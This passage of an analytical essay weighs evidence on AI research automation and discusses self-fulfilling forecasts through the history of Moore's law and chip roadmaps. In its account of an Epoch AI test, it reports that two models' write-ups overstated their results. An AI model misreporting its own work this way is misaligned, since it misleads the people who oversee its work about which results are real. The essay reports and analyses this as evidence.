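The cause of the change is unclear. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the recent rate reflects a backlog, and the average change from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, roughly 0.06 a year, is a better guide.

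The predicted date depends heavily on the rate of progress assumed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to appear as the error nears 0.70. The error would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, a year at the average rate, and nearly three years at the old rate.

The measure has other problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because most progress between them came from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Broader indices of ability don't show the same sudden break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested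 that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so even a forecaster who knew next year's score exactly couldn't say what the model would be able to do.

### Work without an answer key

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such tasks by letting them try repeatedly and rewarding right answers. This training is much harder when nobody agrees on the right answer, or when the answer takes years to find out.

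METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the group's standard for an employee.

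Epoch AI also tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. It gave them thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method and didn't fully solve the task.

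This is the most direct evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since inventing training methods is a central part of the job. But it comes from a single, very hard task. People notice the new methods that worked, and most human researchers who spent a few thousand dollars on the same problem would presumably have failed too. Me-too optimists should worry more about the overstated write-ups, because a company that automates its research needs to know which results are real.

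The best data on real work come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

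In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that the graphs mislead. He estimates that agents can complete tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected them to be up to ten times as long, because an expert who knows the code works faster than the programmers it timed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

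OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. The table fits a curve of the kind METR uses through the two published points for each month.

| Success rate required | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the pattern suggests how both sides could be right. At 50%, the task length doubled about every five months, a little slower than on METR's tasks, while at 80% it barely changed. Agents got much better at sometimes finishing a long job but only slightly better at reliably finishing a short one. If this continues, researchers who can check results easily will get much more done, and companies will still need them. The forecasts for 2027 require the 80% length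 to start growing like the 50% length.

### How fast institutions change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept most of the evidence for rapid progress but don't expect superintelligence to remake society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones, and argue that people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

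Companies' caution suggests that adoption of AI will lag behind its abilities. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, written by an enthusiast for technological growth, argues that a new record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control. A hospital that wants an AI to prescribe drugs has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, and a better model would speed up only part of that process.

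The argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company can let agents run its experiments without anyone's permission, and its researchers already use them heavily. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing on agents per day in October. Institutions can slow this work by limiting chips, electricity or training, but not by adopting AI slowly. The chasm between tasks that Kapoor and his colleagues describe is a better reason for doubt, because choosing what to research is open-ended even in a company that adopts AI immediately.

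Their view is therefore partly compatible with the AI Futures Project's. By the end of 2027, a company might prefer its machines to its researchers while most hospitals, schools and courts worked much as they do now. If companies still depended on their researchers then, the project would have been wrong about the date, and it has stated its prediction clearly enough for anyone to check.

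## When belief in inevitability shapes the outcome

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, so it doesn't regard one as inevitable. Strictly speaking, an event is inevitable if nobody could prevent it, like next year's eclipses, but people who call advanced AI inevitable often mean something weaker.

| Claim | What would show it to be false |
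| --- | --- |
| Advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does | Everyone stops building it, and it doesn't arrive |
| It will arrive because rivals will build it if we don't | The rivals stop too, by agreement or because somebody makes them |
| It will arrive if investment continues | Investors keep paying, and it doesn't arrive |

The strict claim that advanced AI is inevitable is very probably false. The best chips come from a few enormously expensive factories, and governments could at least delay advanced AI for a long time by closing them.

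The claim about rivals, which Vinge made in 1993, is harder to dismiss. Rivals can refute it only by stopping together. If one company stops alone and a competitor takes its customers, that will seem to confirm the claim.

Investors who withdraw their money may prevent advanced AI, but they don't refute the claim that continued investment would produce it. Such a claim can persist for decades. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion energy, recognises the old assurance that utopia is "just one round of investment away" in the talk of superintelligence.

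### Lanier on responsibility

Lanier ended his manifesto by arguing that "individual people who do specific things" would be responsible for whatever technology brought about. He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", and saw no difference between machine autonomy and people abdicating their responsibility. He also compared the totalists' outlook to Marxism, because both include a doctrine of historical predestination.

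He doesn't spell out how the prophecy fulfils itself. Presumably, people who could direct or stop technology don't try because they believe it develops by itself, and it then develops without their direction, as they expected.

Believing that a technology is inevitable may keep people from opposing it, but it doesn't explain well why others build it. An engineer who really thought AI would arrive whatever anyone did would have no reason to work weekends on it. She works because she thinks the result depends on her effort, or because she wants her company to get there first.

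Lanier also goes too far in saying that there is no difference between autonomy and abdication, a claim his moral point doesn't need. A driverless train closes its doors without human approval, but the company that put it into service is still responsible if the doors trap a passenger.

### How Moore's law became a target

Moore's law is the best-documented case of reflexivity, the capacity of a forecast to change the outcome it predicts. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, Moore first wrote his 1965 forecast as an internal document to encourage his company's customers to use the most advanced chips. He predicted 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, and he was about right.

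Belief in Moore's law can't explain its early success. In an interview with Mollick (2006), Moore said of his 1975 revision, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Yet by the late 1970s the number of components on a chip was doubling about every two years, as he had predicted.

Moore's law also looked more accurate than it was because people kept changing it. Mollick, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that the name had referred to several different laws over time. Moore revised the law himself, and journalists later liked to quote a doubling time of 18 months. But when Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, he found that their density had doubled about every 26 months. Moore also left chips from 1965 to 1968 off his graph because they didn't come close to the technical limit.

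Mollick thinks foreign competition turned the trend into a rule. Around 1980, American companies tried to make their 64K memory chips with new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and they ran late. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans. In earlier years such a delay would have postponed the whole generation, but after this a company that fell behind the trend could expect to lose its customers.

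The economist Flamm (2004) writes in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that there was "nothing inevitable about Moore's Law". He suggests that companies kept to its timetable because they expected their competitors to, and that they might have earned more if they had all gone slower.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two companies each decide whether to release a new generation of chips after two years or three. The numbers are one company's profits.

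| | Rival takes three years | Rival takes two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company takes three years | 10 | 2 |
| Company takes two years | 9 | 7 |

If the company is sure that its rival will take three years, it should do the same and earn 10. If it is sure that the rival will take two, it should hurry too and earn 7 instead of 2. Either pace can therefore last, and which one does depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these numbers, the company should hurry if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will hurry.

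If the payoff for beating a slow rival were 12 instead of 9, the company should hurry whatever it expects its rival to do. Persuading everybody that the race isn't inevitable would then no longer stop it, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement.

In 1992 the American chip industry made its expectations explicit in its first national roadmap, which listed the technologies the next chips would require and when they would be needed. *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, an article in IEEE Spectrum by the historian Cyrus Mody, explains why the industry needed a common target. Chipmaking takes many interdependent steps, and the companies, universities and agencies that develop them can't see all of one another's work. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer 2020) adds that Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law and established the roadmaps because Intel depended on other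 companies for its materials and machines. The roadmaps also helped Intel to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

The pace did pick up. The 1994 roadmap called for a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, but companies introduced the next one a year early, and the 1997 roadmap planned for another two-year interval. Each generation halves the area a component takes up. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, the cost per component falls by 21% a year on a three-year cycle and by 29% on a two-year cycle.

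But companies ignored the roadmap when its 1999 edition called for a return to the slower cycle. Growing competition from Korea and Taiwan could have made them hurry even without the roadmap. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to work out how much the coordination contributed.

Scholars disagree about how much of Moore's law was a human choice. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) say that the way chips are made can't explain why the law held so well. In their view, it held because people in industry, science and government judged one another's results by it and worked towards the values it predicted. The historian David Brock, whom Mody quotes, compares Moore's law to a law passed by Congress. Kevin Kelly argues instead that the pace comes from the materials themselves and that people can do little to change it.

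On his blog, The Technium, Kelly discusses a curve that predicted Sputnik's launch in 1957 and a Moon landing about thirty years before most visionaries expected one. He asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or reflected a trend rooted in technology. The Moon landings ended in 1972 after the American government stopped paying for more, which suggests that money mattered a great deal.

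### The limit the target couldn't move

Disco and van der Meulen's explanation leaves out too much physics, as the history of clock speed shows. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* reproduces the 2001 roadmap's figures, which rise from 1,684 megahertz in 2001 to 6,739 in 2007. In practice, speeds levelled off at around 4,000 megahertz.

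Heat was the main obstacle. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, the capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value. If they can cut the voltage by the same proportion, they can raise the frequency by a factor of 1.4, and each transistor will use about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4). Each transistor also takes up about half the area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

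But small transistors leak current even when they are off, and lowering the voltage made the leakage harder to control. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage, the same step left each transistor using about as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1) in half the space, so every square millimetre produced about twice as much heat.

Engineers had known about the leakage since at least 1974, but *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, research posted on an online forum, found that the roadmaps remained far too optimistic until 2005. The 2007 edition cut the expected growth in clock speed from about 17% a year to 8%, which lowers the increase over fifteen years from tenfold to threefold.

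The roadmaps described their figures as targets, not firm predictions, so the industry wasn't simply bad at forecasting. The same companies, using the same roadmaps, kept putting more transistors on a chip while clock speeds stalled. A shared target helped them where a physical solution existed but did very little elsewhere.

### From forecast to money to capability

Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, argue that AI forecasts, like Moore's law, can influence what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment or making people complacent. The researchers also warn that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

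Their example of the danger is FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced how well its o3 model had done. (RAND's own position is a little awkward, since the language models that drafted its review came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.)

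The RAND review doesn't fully follow its own warning. It rates capital investment as a highly robust signal of where AI is going because investors have money at stake. But if forecasts attract investment, a forecaster who treats that investment as independent evidence is partly counting the earlier forecasts twice.

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more political argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which investors fund AI because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to protect their national champions. He argues that other approaches to AI then get too little support, and the future comes to match the prediction because the prediction "commanded resources".

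By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed themselves to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total is spread over multiple years and includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years. Some of the items are unrelated to AI, so the total is not purely a bet on AGI.

| Step | Evidence for it | What is missing |
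| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts persuade companies and investors to spend | Companies raise money by describing what AI will do | How much they would have spent anyway |
| The money buys computing power | The commitments Bloomberg counted | How much of the total is for AI |
| Computing power makes models more capable | Performance has improved fairly regularly with computing | Whether it will keep doing so |
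| Better models bring forecasts forward | The AI Futures Project moved its dates after new measurements | How far forecasters copy one another |

O'Sullivan's case depends most on the link between forecasts and spending, but he gives no data for it. AI companies already have many paying customers, and a cloud company that had never heard of AGI but expected ordinary growth in demand would also build data centres, though probably fewer. Researchers could estimate the effect of the forecasts by comparing the spending of companies with similar sales but different expectations of AGI, or by reading what executives told their boards before the spending was approved.

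His claim that other approaches lose funding has the same gap. A field may narrow because all the funding follows a popular prediction, or because the alternatives don't work as well. Chipmakers once used at least eleven families of logic circuit, and Mollick reports that nearly all of them proved to have flaws that made them unsuitable for complex chips.

O'Sullivan also argues that forecasters keep AGI five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify investment and far enough off to postpone accountability. That describes many older predictions quite well, but it doesn't fit people who name 2027 or 2028, since they will have to account for their forecasts soon.

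It is also unclear how much belief contributes to the race between AI companies. If the race resembles the first version of the chip example, a company that stopped expecting its rivals to hurry could slow down, and talk of inevitability does harm. If the prize for getting ahead is large enough, the companies will race whatever they say about inevitability. The distrust of competitors that Jacob Coxon described at Anthropic could drive a race in either case.

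### Forecasts that change their own odds

A forecast can help cause an outcome and still be accurate, as Moore's was, so forecasters have a good reply to part of this criticism. But when a forecast is self-fulfilling, its success is weaker evidence that the forecaster knew anything.

Suppose that announcing a probability *f* for some breakthrough attracts enough money to make the true probability 0.1 + 0.8*f*. Announcing 90% then makes the true probability 82%, while announcing 10% makes it 18%. Both forecasts turn out to be nearly right, even though they are 80 percentage points apart.

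Warnings should work the other way. If announcing a probability *f* of disaster makes people careful enough to bring the true probability to 0.4 − 0.6*f*, a forecaster who announces 40% cuts the risk to 16%. She has overstated the danger and probably done some good. If she had announced 25%, she would have been exactly right, but the risk would have been 25%.

Programmers spent the late 1990s repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little broke on 1 January 2000. It would be silly to grade the warnings as if nobody had acted on them. But anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. A forecaster can guard against this by stating in advance how likely the disaster is if nobody acts and how likely it is if people take a particular step. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these, mainly because officials can use them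 to choose between policies.

A warning can also encourage what it warns against. If Transformer is right, writings about AI doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

### Commercial interest or faith

O'Sullivan thinks profit, not a wish to save humanity, explains the rhetoric. His main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Microsoft, the company's chief funder, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and many employees threatened to leave. Altman returned, and the board members he had clashed with resigned.

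The episode shows that Microsoft's money counted for more than the board's authority, but it shows much less about what the employees believed. Some may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, and others may have thought Altman was humanity's best chance.

We would expect someone who repeats a belief for profit to drop it once it harms their interests, whereas a sincere believer may not. Commercial interest therefore doesn't explain Coxon's resignation very well, or his colleagues' public support for him.

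The critique does better with executives who tell governments that nobody can stop AI and tell investors that AI needs their money. The two messages are consistent if somebody will build AI regardless and enough money would let the executive's company build it first. An executive could say this sincerely, but a company that cared only about raising money and avoiding regulation would want to say the same thing, so the words alone don't reveal the motive.

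Moore's law didn't depend on faith. Lécuyer describes it as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports that for a long time Moore couldn't bring himself to use the name "Moore's law", and that he relaxed only when the law had begun to drive the industry as well as record its progress. Commercial interest probably also explains why AI companies spread the language of inevitability so widely, even where the people using it are sincere. But a forecaster can't tell from that interest whether the machines will work. Chipmakers, for example, had commercial reasons to promise both more transistors and much faster clocks, but delivered only the transistors.
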